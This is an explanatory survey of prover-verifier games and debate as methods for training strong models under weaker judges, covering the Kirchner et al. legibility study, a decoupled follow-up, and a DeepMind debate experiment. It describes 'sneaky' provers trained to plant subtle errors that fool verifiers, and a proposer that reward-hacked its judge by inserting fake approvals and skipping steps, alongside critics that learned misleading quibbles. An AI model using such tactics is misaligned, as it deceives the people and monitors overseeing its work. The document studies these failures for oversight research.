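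The theorem of Anil and colleagues also requires the prover's message to be a fixed function of the problem and the verifier to be a mixture of fixed decision rules. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that without these restrictions, for some problems that have a valid proof system, reaching the equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding one. They restore the link between equilibria and valid proof systems with a game in which the players can exchange several messages and the losses depend on the worst case instead of the average. The worst case matters because completeness and soundness apply to every problem, and a verifier with a low average loss can still fail every time on a few problems.

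### From yes-or-no questions to written solutions

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) adapts the game to language models and grade-school mathematics. The verifier reads a written solution and estimates whether the final answer is correct, rather than answering the question itself. The prover tries to write solutions that the verifier accepts, and it plays two roles, a "helpful" one in which the solutions should be correct and a "sneaky" one in which they should be incorrect.

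Write *x* for a problem and *z* for a solution. Let *c*(*x*, *z*) be 1 if the solution's final answer is correct and 0 if it is not, and let *v*(*x*, *z*) be the verifier's score, between 0 and 1. The helpful prover writes the solution *h*(*x*). The two properties are then

- completeness: for every *x*, *c*(*x*, *h*(*x*)) = 1 and *v*(*x*, *h*(*x*)) = 1
- soundness: for every *x* and every prover π′ in the same model family, if *c*(*x*, π′(*x*)) = 0 then *v*(*x*, π′(*x*)) = 0

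The definition requires that the helpful prover solve every problem, that the verifier accept all its solutions, and that no model in the same family be able to get a wrong solution accepted. Considering only one model family makes soundness easier to achieve than under the classical definition. Kirchner and colleagues chose this restriction because they want to know whether one system can trust another of a certain size, architecture and training.

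The OpenAI definition of completeness also requires the prover to solve every problem correctly, so a model that solves 80% of problems and explains each of those perfectly still fails. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, object that a model can be wrong on some problems and still give checkable solutions to the others. They require only that the verifier accept the prover's solution whenever its answer is correct.

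### The equilibrium theorem

The theorem of Kirchner and colleagues connects these properties to the players' rewards. Let *h* and *s* stand for the helpful and the sneaky solution to a problem *x*. The verifier maximizes

*R*_V = −½ E[*l*(*v*(*x*, *h*), *c*(*x*, *h*)) + *l*(*v*(*x*, *s*), *c*(*x*, *s*))]

where the loss *l* is zero when the score matches the truth and positive otherwise. The prover maximizes

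*R*_P = ½ E[*r*(*v*(*x*, *h*), *c*(*x*, *h*)) + *r*(*v*(*x*, *s*), 1 − *c*(*x*, *s*))]

The second argument of *r*, call it *q*, is 1 when the solution fits the prover's role, so a correct solution fits the helpful role and an incorrect one fits the sneaky role. The reward must meet two conditions:

- *r*(*v*₁, 1) > *r*(*v*₂, 0) for all scores *v*₁ and *v*₂, so any solution that fits the role earns more than any that does not
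- *r*(*v*₁, 1) > *r*(*v*₂, 1) whenever *v*₁ > *v*₂, so among solutions that fit the role, the more convincing one earns more

The theorem assumes that the prover can be any deterministic function from problems to solutions. Under this assumption, a verifier and a helpful prover are complete and sound exactly when they and some sneaky prover form a Stackelberg equilibrium in which the verifier leads.

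For one direction of the proof, suppose both properties hold. Then the verifier makes no errors and the helpful prover already gets the maximum reward. The sneaky prover gets zero for every wrong answer and would get even less for a right one, so no player gains by changing its strategy. For the other direction, suppose the players are at an equilibrium in which the verifier makes no errors. If the helpful prover gave a wrong answer to some problem, it could get a higher reward by switching to a right one. If the verifier gave a positive score to any wrong solution, the sneaky prover could get a higher reward by using it. Neither can happen at an equilibrium, so both properties hold.

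This second half assumes that the verifier can reach zero loss. Kim and Lee, who prove a similar theorem in much the same way, state that this is possible because the verifier's options include a perfect classifier. That is a strong assumption for a small model. Correctness here depends only on the final answer, so a verifier that could classify every possible solution could find the answer without a prover, by testing bare candidate answers one by one. The proof still works under a weaker assumption, that some available verifier rejects every wrong solution and accepts at least one way of writing up the right answer to each problem. Anil and colleagues explicitly make an assumption of this kind. Whether a given small model meets it on a given type of problem is an empirical question that the theorem doesn't help answer.

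Real language models violate other assumptions too. They sample their outputs at random, and they can represent only some of the possible functions from problems to solutions. Training neural networks is also not guaranteed to find the equilibrium efficiently. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge these limits and aim for an approximate version, in which the helpful prover is usually right, the verifier accepts most of its correct solutions, and the verifier rarely accepts wrong solutions from provers that have trained against it for a limited time.

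### One round of training

In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the prover and verifier were models from the GPT-4 family with some light training on mathematical text. The prover's pretraining used about a thousand times as much computing power as the verifier's. The researchers added 100,000 synthetic problems to a standard set of grade-school math problems, then trained the verifier on one half of the total and the prover on the other, so the two models shared no training problems.

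Each round starts by retraining the verifier from its original weights on solutions from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds. The researchers balance each prover's solutions so that half are correct, and keep the number of solutions per problem constant. In the first round, only the original prover's solutions exist, so the wrong ones contain ordinary mistakes. Later rounds add wrong solutions that a sneaky prover wrote to fool an earlier verifier.

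In training, the verifier's score *V* can be any number and need not lie between 0 and 1. For a correct solution *z*₊ and an incorrect solution *z*₋ to the same problem, the loss is

−log σ(*V*(*x*, *z*₊) − *V*(*x*, *z*₋)) + λ*V*²

where σ is the logistic function and the second term is averaged over solutions. If the verifier scores the correct solution one point higher, the first term is 0.31, and if it scores the correct solution one point lower, 1.31. Only the difference matters to this term, so the verifier could add any constant to all its scores for a problem without changing it. The second term prevents that by keeping scores close to zero. The paper prints the first term without its minus sign, which would reward the verifier for ranking wrong solutions higher, but the accompanying text makes the intention clear.

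The verifier then stays fixed while the prover trains, also from its original weights. A single model plays both the helpful and the sneaky prover, and the prompt assigns each role with equal probability. The sneaky prompt presents the task as a study aid. It tells the model to slip a subtle flaw into the solution without pointing it out, and says the model will get negative feedback if the flaw is obvious or the answer stays the same. PPO, which the Anthropic debate project also used, then updates the model, with a small penalty for moving far from its original behaviour.

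In the main run, this phase stopped once the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. The new solutions then went into the training data for the next verifier, so the next sneaky prover had to find a different way to fool it. OpenAI says the process ends when the sneaky prover can no longer fool the verifier.

Training fixes the verifier before the prover responds, which imitates the order of play in the theorem. But a Stackelberg leader's strategy accounts for every possible response, whereas this verifier can be trained against a weakness only after some prover has exploited it, so any flaw that no sneaky prover finds will remain.

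### Three rewards for the prover

Kirchner and colleagues tried three rewards. The one they found most effective for legibility is called Signed Relative Convincingness. The prover writes a batch of solutions to one problem in one role, and the average score of the batch is subtracted from each solution's score to give a normalized score *V*′. The reward is

- *V*′, if *V*′ > 0 and the solution fits the role
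- −*V*′, if *V*′ > 0 and the solution does not fit the role
- −1, if *V*′ ≤ 0

The Correctness-Gated Convincingness reward is the verifier's score *V* when the solution fits the role, and −2, which is lower than almost any score, when it does not. The last option, iterative Goodharting, is named after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. It has no roles, and the reward is *V* whether the solution is right or wrong.

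Suppose the prover, in its helpful role, writes four solutions with the invented scores 2, 1, 0 and −1. The average is 0.5.

| Solution | Score *V* | Normalized *V*′ | Signed relative | Correctness-gated | Goodharting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| B, wrong | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 | 1 |
| C, correct | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| D, wrong | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

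All three rewards rank A, which is correct and convincing, highest, but they rank B and C differently. Under the signed relative reward, the fairly convincing wrong solution B earns −0.5 and the unconvincing correct solution C earns −1, so training favours the wrong one. This violates the theorem's first condition, which requires a solution that fits the role to always earn more than one that does not. The correctness-gated reward satisfies that condition. Goodharting violates it more thoroughly, because the prover's reward does not depend on correctness.

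The reversal between B and C is limited because a wrong solution with a normalized score above 1 would earn less than −1, so the helpful prover cannot gain by being wrong and extremely convincing. Even when every solution in the batch is correct, those with below-average scores earn the flat −1. Training therefore keeps pushing the prover to make its solutions more convincing after it has learned to solve the problem.

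Kirchner and colleagues deliberately allowed the departure. They put convincing the verifier ahead of fitting the role because this helped training converge. With the correctness-gated reward, the sneaky prover quickly learned to give wrong answers but was slow to make them convincing. The researchers suspect that the two roles then developed different styles. Most correct solutions in the verifier's data come from the helpful role and most wrong ones from the sneaky role, so a verifier can score well by recognizing the style without checking the mathematics. A reward that first pushes both roles towards whatever the verifier scores highly may keep their styles closer.

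Kim and Lee adapted the signed relative reward to remove the reversal. In their game, a solution that violates its role earns −2, and so does one that fits its role but scores below average. A violation can therefore tie with an unconvincing solution but not beat it.

### What separates the game from debate

Kirchner and colleagues compare their setup to a debate in which the two sides each give one speech at the same time, but they consider it closer to consultancy because the verifier never sees the two sides together.

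| | Debate | Prover-verifier training |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge or verifier reads | Arguments from both players | One solution |
| Who points out a flaw | The opponent | Nobody |
| What happens to the judge or verifier | It usually stays fixed | It retrains every round |
| What sets the strong model's reward | The judge's verdict | The verifier's score and the known answer |

Without an opponent to explain an error, the verifier has to notice it alone. The sneaky prover helps only indirectly, by supplying examples for the next verifier to learn from. According to Anil and colleagues, Irving and colleagues expected opposed debaters to make the outcome robust, whereas prover-verifier games are meant to discover a reliable way of proving things.

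A single message also limits what the verifier can check, at least in theory. With ideal players, it can settle questions in the class NP, where every "yes" has a proof that is short and quick to check, like the set of numbers that adds up to 9. Debate can settle questions in PSPACE, a class that also includes every problem in NP and that most computer scientists believe is larger. The limit comes from the lack of conversation rather than the lack of an opponent, since Hammond and Adam-Day show that one prover can also reach PSPACE if the verifier can question it over many rounds. None of this matters much for grade-school mathematics, where a short written solution is enough. (Prover-estimator debate, despite its name, is a form of debate and not a version of this game.)

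The largest practical difference from debate is in the rewards. In debate, they depend only on the judge's verdict, so nobody needs to know the right answer. In the OpenAI game, the verifier's loss and the first two of the prover's rewards depend on the right answer. Under Goodharting, the prover's reward doesn't depend on correctness, but the verifier still learns from labelled solutions. The original game needed known answers only for the verifier, since its prover always argued for "yes".

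On problems with known answers, RLVR can make the model accurate without a verifier. The prover-verifier game can also make its solutions easier to check. This helps with questions nobody can answer yet only if a prover that learned to write checkable solutions on labelled problems also writes them for those questions. Kirchner and colleagues hope that training on many subjects would have this effect, but they trained on a single dataset and did not test it.

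## What prover-verifier training did to accuracy and legibility

Prover-verifier training made a model more accurate while keeping its solutions easy to check, but accuracy rose only about half as much as it would have with training on correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues measured this trade-off in 2024 on grade-school math, testing how easily people could check the solutions under a time limit. A 2026 follow-up avoided nearly all the loss in accuracy but did not include a test with people.

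### Correct answers that people struggled to check

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues also trained the prover without a verifier, using RLVR that rewarded only a final answer matching the known one. Accuracy rose sharply, but the solutions grew longer because the prover solved each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, even when the final answer was right. At about 8,000 training steps, solutions began to hit the length limit and accuracy dropped.

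The researchers then gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct. The contractors could not use a calculator or scratch paper, and were instructed to be lenient about clumsy language. Each person saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each model, so guessing would be right half the time. The researchers excluded four people who did no better than guessing, and collected 15,983 judgments.

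People could reliably tell the starting model's right solutions from its wrong ones. When they checked solutions from the model trained only for correctness, they took longer and, according to OpenAI, made nearly twice as many errors. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model could not reliably solve, where checking is most useful.

Harder problems may explain part of this drop. The researchers left out problems that a model got right in all 128 attempts or wrong in all 128. A more accurate model gets more of the easy problems right every time, so the problems left for people to check may have been harder. But this probably isn't the whole explanation, given how unreadable the late solutions were.

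Kirchner's team found that people had more trouble checking a model's work after it was trained for correctness than before. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, a model rewarded for true correctness misled people much less than one rewarded for approval. These results can both hold, because rewarding correct answers encourages neither deception nor clear writing.

### Accuracy and checking over the rounds

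Prover-verifier training improved the helpful prover's accuracy from round to round. People also became faster and more accurate at judging its solutions. By the last round, people judged the prover's solutions about as well as the starting model's, although the prover was now much better at math.

Kim and Lee put the accuracy of the prover-verifier model at 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness. OpenAI says the method achieved half of the possible gain, which implies the starting model was right about 40% of the time.

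| Model | Approximate accuracy | Human errors when checking its solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40% | Baseline |
| Trained only for correctness | 80% | Nearly twice the baseline |
| Prover-verifier training, last round | 60% | About the same as the baseline |

People's accuracy at checking solutions rose over the rounds, but only to what it had been with the starting model's solutions, so solutions from the early rounds must have been harder to check than the starting model's. The training improved legibility compared with its own early rounds and with correctness-only training, but not compared with the starting model.

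One published problem shows how the prover's writing changed. Aliya is 3 years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The starting model solved this in two short lines. By round 5, the prover named the person whose age it was calculating, restated the relevant fact and wrote out the multiplication, although the reward didn't specify this format.

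Progress within a round was less steady. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, possibly because the helpful and sneaky provers shared one set of weights.

### A verifier that was harder to fool

To test the verifiers, Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers solely to fool them. These provers shared no weights with a helpful prover. With two of the three rewards, an attack succeeded once 95% of the prover's answers were wrong and its wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. With the third reward, the verifier's score alone, an attack succeeded once the prover's accuracy fell below 20%.

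Over five rounds, attacks took more and more training steps to succeed. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier from after the first round. A verifier with a thousandth of the compute was easier to fool, and two of the three attacks kept working until the fifth round.

Verifiers from later rounds were also better at picking out correct solutions. The researchers gave each verifier equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to the same problem, all from the helpful prover of the same round, and checked whether the solution it scored highest was correct. The prover's rising accuracy can't explain the improvement, because half of the solutions were always wrong.

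These tests cover only a few ways of attacking a verifier. The researchers acknowledge that there is no simple way to check a verifier against every prover in the same model family, as their definition of soundness requires.

### Smaller mistakes in wrong solutions

As the verifiers improved, the sneaky prover had to make errors that were harder to find. On the problem about ages, an early sneaky solution correctly gives Shawna's age as 9 but miscalculates 5 times 9 as 36. A solution from round 3 multiplies Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which makes Shawna 15 and her father 75. Every multiplication is correct, so a reader has to compare the solution with the problem to find the mistake.

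Another solution from round 3 is about two people who share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. A gallon covers 400 square feet and costs $50. The prover writes that 1,150 divided by 400 is 3.25 and rounds up to 4 gallons, or $100 each. The correct result is 2.875, so they need 3 gallons and pay $75 each. Someone with 45 seconds and no calculator could easily miss the division error.

GPT-4's ratings of small portions of the sneaky solutions showed the same change on a larger scale. In later rounds, the worst portion of a solution still scored very low, but the average across portions rose. The solutions still contained a clear error, but more of the text around it was sound.

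It is much less certain that people also found the later solutions harder to judge. In a pilot study, ten people with one minute per solution judged sneaky solutions fairly well, but less well in later rounds. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue alone could have caused the decline, and practice could have made a real decline look smaller. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed for this reason, although their abstract reports the decline without a caveat.

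The wrong solutions in the main human study were mistakes that the helpful prover made while trying to be right. The study therefore shows that people can catch such a model's honest errors. Only the pilot tested people on sneaky solutions, which came from a model that was trying to mislead.

### How weak the verifier should be

The training behaved similarly for verifiers with about 1/1,000 to 1/60 of the prover's compute. Kirchner and colleagues had trouble with verifiers that had less or more compute than that.

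With a verifier at 1/10,000, training was unstable and produced weak provers that wrote badly. One sample answer to the problem about ages begins with repeated promises to define "useful concepts", switches from years to dollars, and concludes that somebody paid $385. The verifier may have been too weak to check even simple solutions, so the prover could score well with text that only looked like mathematics.

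When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover became accurate but its solutions were hard to read, and the verifier did not become more robust over the rounds. The researchers suspect that a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier so similar to itself. A strong verifier can also follow explanations that people can't, so training would put less pressure on the prover to write clearly.

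Poor training settings could also explain these failures. The researchers tuned the mix of old and new training examples only for the 1/1,000 verifier and reused that mix for the other sizes. The human results for the equal-sized verifier came from the flawed pilot, and the main human study used only the 1/1,000 verifier.

The judge's strength affected how the stronger model wrote, and this matters more for debate than which sizes worked. A developer can choose a model judge of a suitable size, but human judges don't get stronger as models improve. If training can fail because a prover is too far ahead of its verifier, training directly against human judges could also stop working once a model becomes too capable.

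### Results with the other rewards

The main results used the signed relative reward, which worked better than the correctness-gated reward, which puts fitting the role ahead of convincing the verifier. The number of steps the sneaky prover needed to fool the verifier fell between rounds 1 and 3 and did not start rising until round 5.

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the two roles had developed different styles under this reward, so they trained a very small classifier to tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones. In the main run, the classifier was almost perfect by the end of the first round but close to guessing throughout the last. With the correctness-gated reward, the two kinds of solution stayed easy to tell apart. They did not test these solutions on people.

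The Goodharting runs rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score. Each round continued until the prover's accuracy fell below 20%, and the next verifier trained on right and wrong solutions from every stage of that decline. The decline generally took longer to appear in later rounds. Verifiers with about 1/300 to 1/100 of the prover's compute benefited most, and some verifiers eventually withstood all 8,000 training steps.

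But people were not significantly better at judging solutions from later Goodharting rounds than from earlier ones. This result also comes from the pilot, so it is only weak evidence that a verifier can become harder to fool without the prover's solutions becoming easier for people to check.

### The legibility tax

The 20-point gap in accuracy between the two trained models is the legibility tax. The name comes from the broader idea of an alignment tax, which is anything extra lost or spent in aligning an AI system. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022) separates lost performance from development expenses and the time needed to get a model ready for deployment. Such taxes matter because companies in a competitive market may not use a safety method that makes their product worse. The legibility tax is a loss in performance, though repeated rounds of training also add to the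 other two taxes.

Whether the tax is worth paying depends on what people do with the solutions. Suppose they misjudge 30% of the solutions from the model trained only for correctness, and 15% of those from the prover-verifier model. These two error rates are invented. With accuracies of 80% and 60%, and 100 problems for each model, people would accept:

- 56 right and 6 wrong answers from the model trained only for correctness
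- 51 right and 6 wrong answers from the prover-verifier model

In this example the more legible model has no advantage, because people catch a larger share of its errors but it makes more of them. The calculation assumes that neither model is trying to get wrong answers accepted. If one were, people might misjudge far more than 30% of its unreadable solutions, and legibility would matter more.

Kirchner and colleagues think they may have overstated the legibility tax. They could have stopped correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but its solutions were easier to read, though they know of no principled way to choose that point. They also used the same text for the model's reasoning and its explanation, even though a model may need to try several approaches to find an answer and a reader needs only the one that worked.

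Newer models show a similar tension between accuracy and legibility. For *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg and Sridhar (2026) collected 84,000 reasoning traces (the text a model writes while working towards an answer) from 12 models. They gave weaker models incomplete traces and measured how well those models could finish the task. Traces from the best-performing models and from the most efficient ones were among the least useful. A short trace can therefore be hard to use because it leaves out steps that a weaker model needs. The study compares finished models, so it can't show that training for correctness caused the problem.

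### A separate model to explain the answer

Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem in any way and training another to turn its work into a readable solution. This would protect accuracy and avoid putting pressure on the first model's reasoning, which they feared could teach it to hide its intentions. Kim and Lee built such a system in 2026 and called the method a decoupled prover-verifier game.

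The solver, based on Llama 2 7B, was first trained only to give correct answers to grade-school math problems and was then frozen. A translator, built on the same base model, received the problem and the solver's work. In its faithful role, the translator had to write a clear solution with the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, it also received the correct answer and had to argue convincingly for a wrong one. A 1.5-billion-parameter verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and training alternated between verifier and translator for eight rounds.

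| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier training | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the system lost almost no accuracy. This was easy to achieve because the prompt gave the translator the solver's final answer and told it to end with it. The accuracy figure shows that the translator can copy an answer, but it doesn't show whether the translator's explanations are easier to check.

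The comparison with ordinary prover-verifier training also exaggerates the benefit. The ordinary model had to write a checkable solution straight away, while the decoupled system could first reason at length in the solver's text. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the lack of such reasoning may be another main cause of the 22.3% result. They also used different models and a different training algorithm from OpenAI's. They stopped training the ordinary version at round 4, when the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's score.

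No people judged the solutions. The researchers observed that the translator's writing generally became shorter and more structured, but their own example shows that this isn't enough to make a solution more legible. The problem asks how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. Before training, the faithful translator showed that 42 plus 126 is 168. After eight rounds, it calculated 42 and 126 and then gave 168 without showing the addition.

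The sneaky translator's solution from the same round has the same two steps but gives 126 as the answer. Because the two solutions differ only in the final number, a reader has to supply the missing step to tell which is right. One example can't show how often this happens. A human test like OpenAI's would have been a good way to find out.

Another problem with separating the two jobs is that the faithful translator must defend the solver's answer even when it is wrong, as it was on 43% of the test problems. The translator is then much like a consultant with an assigned position. Kim and Lee note in their proof that both translators are trying to trick the verifier in such cases.

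Their practical reward only partly discourages this. If the solver's answer is wrong, a faithful translation with an above-average verifier score of *s* earns −*s*, while one with a below-average score earns −2. The researchers scaled the scores of four translations at a time to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the highest can't exceed √3, or about 1.7. A convincing defence of a wrong answer, with an above-average score, therefore always earns more than one with a below-average score. The system relies on the verifier to catch these errors, so the missing evidence about checking matters more than the accuracy it preserved.

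### What carries over to debate

The prover-verifier results offer some support for using a weak model in place of human judges. People took no part in the training, but solutions written for a small verifier stayed easy for people to check, unlike solutions written only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that legibility carried over to people. Debate training with a model judge depends on a similar transfer, since it aims to produce arguments and answers that people can also judge.

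Legibility may transfer from small models to people more easily in grade-school math than elsewhere, because the solutions consist of short steps that a small model and a hurried person can check in much the same way. People and weaker models reacted differently to the same debates on the factual questions that Carro and colleagues used. Roytburg and Sridhar also found that their measure better predicted whether weak models could verify mathematical and logical traces than factual ones.

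People also make mistakes, but classical interactive proofs assume a verifier that carries out every check exactly, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out. A person who runs out of time can miss an error even when the solution contains everything needed to expose it. Training against a model verifier can make solutions easier to check, but it can't guarantee that a person will check them correctly.

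The training relied on known answers, which is the larger obstacle to applying these results to debate. Kirchner and colleagues expect the method to be less useful where answers are too hard or expensive to collect. They suggest a verifier could instead learn from how consistent or convincing solutions are, but did not try this.

The Goodharting runs are the experiments closest to debate, because the verifier's score was the prover's entire reward. Against a fixed verifier, the prover often learned to give convincing wrong answers, and its accuracy collapsed. Later verifiers took longer to fool, but only because they had been trained on solutions labelled correct or incorrect. This is evidence against using a weak model's verdict as the only reward when nothing else corrects it. It doesn't show whether debate would fail too, because these runs had no opponent to point out the prover's errors.

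In the Anthropic debate project, too, training the judge on correct answers stopped a trick that had worked on a fixed judge. The two projects make a good case for updating the judge during training, but neither shows how to do so on questions without known answers. New human verdicts could be used for those questions, but they would introduce people's errors.

A hand-written verifier avoids some of these problems. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes Self-Proving Models, a 2025 method by Amit and colleagues in which a trained model has to prove each answer to a fixed checking procedure. The procedure must reject wrong answers from any prover, so the model can't gain by finding weaknesses in a learned judge. But the method doesn't work for the questions debate is meant for, because nobody can write such a procedure for them.

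Kirchner and colleagues suggest using the sneaky prover to produce flawed solutions for training critics. This may also be useful for debate. The prover's errors become harder to spot as the verifier improves, so a critic could practise on increasingly difficult examples before debating an opponent.

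## Reinforcement learning with a weaker model as judge

When OpenAI rewarded a prover only for a verifier's score, the prover often learned to write convincing wrong answers, and it had no opposing critic to expose them. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether adding a critic helps, using full reinforcement learning on competition mathematics with a weaker model as judge. The trained model's accuracy rose and then fell without a critic, but with one it rose slightly higher and stayed there, as long as the researchers kept the critiques short. In a smaller experiment with open models, debate also raised accuracy, but the critic learned to persuade the judge to reject correct answers.

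### A proposer, a critic and a judge that never changes

Arnesen and colleagues had told their debaters which answer to defend and measured how accurate the judge became. In the DeepMind study, the proposer chose its own answer, so the researchers could measure whether training improved the answers themselves. They took the problems from a private collection similar to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult high-school competition, and used half for training and half for measuring results.

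The trained model was in the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with fixed weights. The judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. The trained model started slightly below that accuracy and soon exceeded it. The researchers wanted to imitate a likely future in which developers use one generation of models to supervise the training of the next.

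In each debate, the proposer wrote a solution, the critic argued that it was wrong, and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. Both players could first reason without the opponent or the judge seeing it. The judge had instructions to ignore persuasive language and to expect objections even to correct solutions.

The researchers compared debate with RLVR and with an RLAIF baseline, in which the judge read the solution without a critique. Only RLVR used the known answers during training. In the other runs, the researchers used those answers only to measure the results.

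### Training one model in both roles

The judge gave eight independent verdicts on each debate. The proposer's reward was the fraction *r* of verdicts in its favor, and the critic's was 1 − *r*.

One model played both proposer and critic with different prompts, and both roles updated the same weights. For each problem, the training program picked one turn at random. It generated any earlier turns once, sampled several versions of the chosen turn, and continued each version to a verdict. For example, to train the critic, it sampled several critiques of one solution. A critique that left the proposer with two votes out of eight received a reward of 0.75, and one that left it with six received 0.25, so the update favoured the first.

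About half of each batch trained the proposer, and the rest trained the critic. The researchers also cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's to keep two-player training stable. As a result, debate took more training steps to reach its best accuracy.

### How reward can rise while the signal fades

The researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient to track how well the judge separated right answers from wrong ones, and treated a fall in it during training as the sign of reward hacking.

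Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 problems right, both early and late in training. These figures are invented:

| Stage | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Average reward | Judge accuracy | Matthews coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 65 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 0.75 | 85% | 0.63 |
| Late | 69 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 0.96 | 72% | 0.20 |

At the early stage, the judge rejects 5 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so the coefficient is

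(65 × 20 − 10 × 5) / √(75 × 70 × 30 × 25) = 1,250 / 1,984 = 0.63

At the late stage, it rejects 1 right answer and 3 wrong ones:

(69 × 3 − 27 × 1) / √(96 × 70 × 30 × 4) = 180 / 898 = 0.20

The reward has risen by 0.21, although the model is no better at mathematics. Early on, a right answer earns 0.93 on average and a wrong one 0.33, a difference of 0.60. Later they earn 0.99 and 0.90, a difference of only 0.09, so training does little to favour right answers over wrong ones that the judge scores highly.

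The coefficient also depends on how many answers are right, so it can change even if the judge's behavior stays the same. This probably mattered little in the DeepMind study. A judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones would score 0.62 when 65% of answers are right, and 0.60 when 75% are.

### A small gain in peak accuracy and a lasting plateau

In the baseline, the reward kept rising while the Matthews coefficient fell steadily. Accuracy peaked and then declined. With debate, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

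| Training method | Runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF, no critic | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Debate | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| RLVR | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

The researchers report that debate recovered about 45% of the performance gap, meaning the distance between the peaks of RLAIF and RLVR:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 0.45

This is a large share of a small gap, and the estimate is uncertain. The share would be 23% if debate's true peak were at the lower end of its interval and the other two figures were exact. The upper end of the gap also comes from a single RLVR run.

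The researchers estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has a higher peak than RLAIF. They acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent evidence. They also pooled debate runs with different word limits and prompts, after checking that they behaved similarly.

Kenton and colleagues consider the plateau more important than the extra two points. A developer without an answer key can't tell when the baseline peaks, so they could stop training at 72.6% only by luck. Training for too long does much less harm under debate, at least over the length of these runs.

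The win rate can stay stable while both players improve at the same pace, so the researchers checked whether training had settled by matching proposers against critics from slightly earlier and later in training. The proposer improved for roughly the first 40% of training and the critic for roughly the first 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, and the researchers saw no clear sign of the cycle that Irving and colleagues had feared, in which honest players lose the ability to expose lies.

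### What fooled the judge

The baseline proposer learned to add fake approvals to its solutions, written as if by the judge or an opponent. These appeared in about 90% of solutions 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. The proposer also wrote in an authoritative tone, skipped steps and sometimes declared the problem faulty. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

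In one problem, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on top of a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. At lunch, a colleague learns only that letter 8 has been typed. The task is to count the orders in which the secretary could type the remaining letters. The proposer argued that any of the 128 subsets of letters 1 to 7 might be left, and that letter 9 would then arrive and be typed first. The judge accepted this argument, which the proposer had surrounded with claims that the logic was clear and that the judge would agree.

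The correct answer is 704. The secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or might receive it after typing some of the others. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can take any of *k* + 1 places in the order or be absent, which gives *k* + 2 orders for each subset. A critic could point out the missing cases in a sentence.

In one published debate, a critic did this kind of work. The proposer had to find the smallest possible product of two sums that add up to 8. It calculated a lower bound for one sum and assumed the sum could equal it. In fewer than 100 words, the critic objected that no positive numbers reach that bound. The judge worked through the algebra, agreed and rejected the answer. The critic was right, since the true minimum is about 15.97 and the proposer's answer was about 15.86.

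Proposers trained with a critic did not develop the baseline's tricks, though they still skipped steps and occasionally called a problem faulty. The critics became less honest. They often conceded early in training that a solution was correct, but rarely did by the end. They correctly pointed out missing steps but also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. They won some votes with these quibbles, but seldom a majority.

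Changing the prompt didn't prevent this. One prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions and never mislead the judge, while another told it to make the strongest case against every solution. After training, critics behaved the same way with either prompt because they earned the same reward for winning.

### Tricks spread more easily than mathematics

When the researchers repeated the training with a fifth of the data, reward hacking set in faster. The smaller dataset also hurt RLVR, whose reward rose quickly on the training problems but lagged far behind on new ones. This gap was much smaller with a judge.

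The likely reason is that the judge has the same weakness on every problem, whereas each problem may need different mathematics. A model that learns a trick for fooling the judge on a few problems can use it on all the others. Removing most of the problems on which the judge is easy to fool may not be enough, because the model could still learn the trick from the few that remain.

### Critiques had to be short

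In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew longer and longer. The judge favoured length, and the critic soon won on almost every problem. In a post about the study, Kenton and colleagues add that accuracy collapsed in these runs.

If the critic convinces the judge to reject every solution to a problem, the proposer learns nothing, because right and wrong solutions earn the same reward. The critic has an advantage because it can tailor its attack to a solution it has already read, while the proposer must write a solution that will survive any attack.

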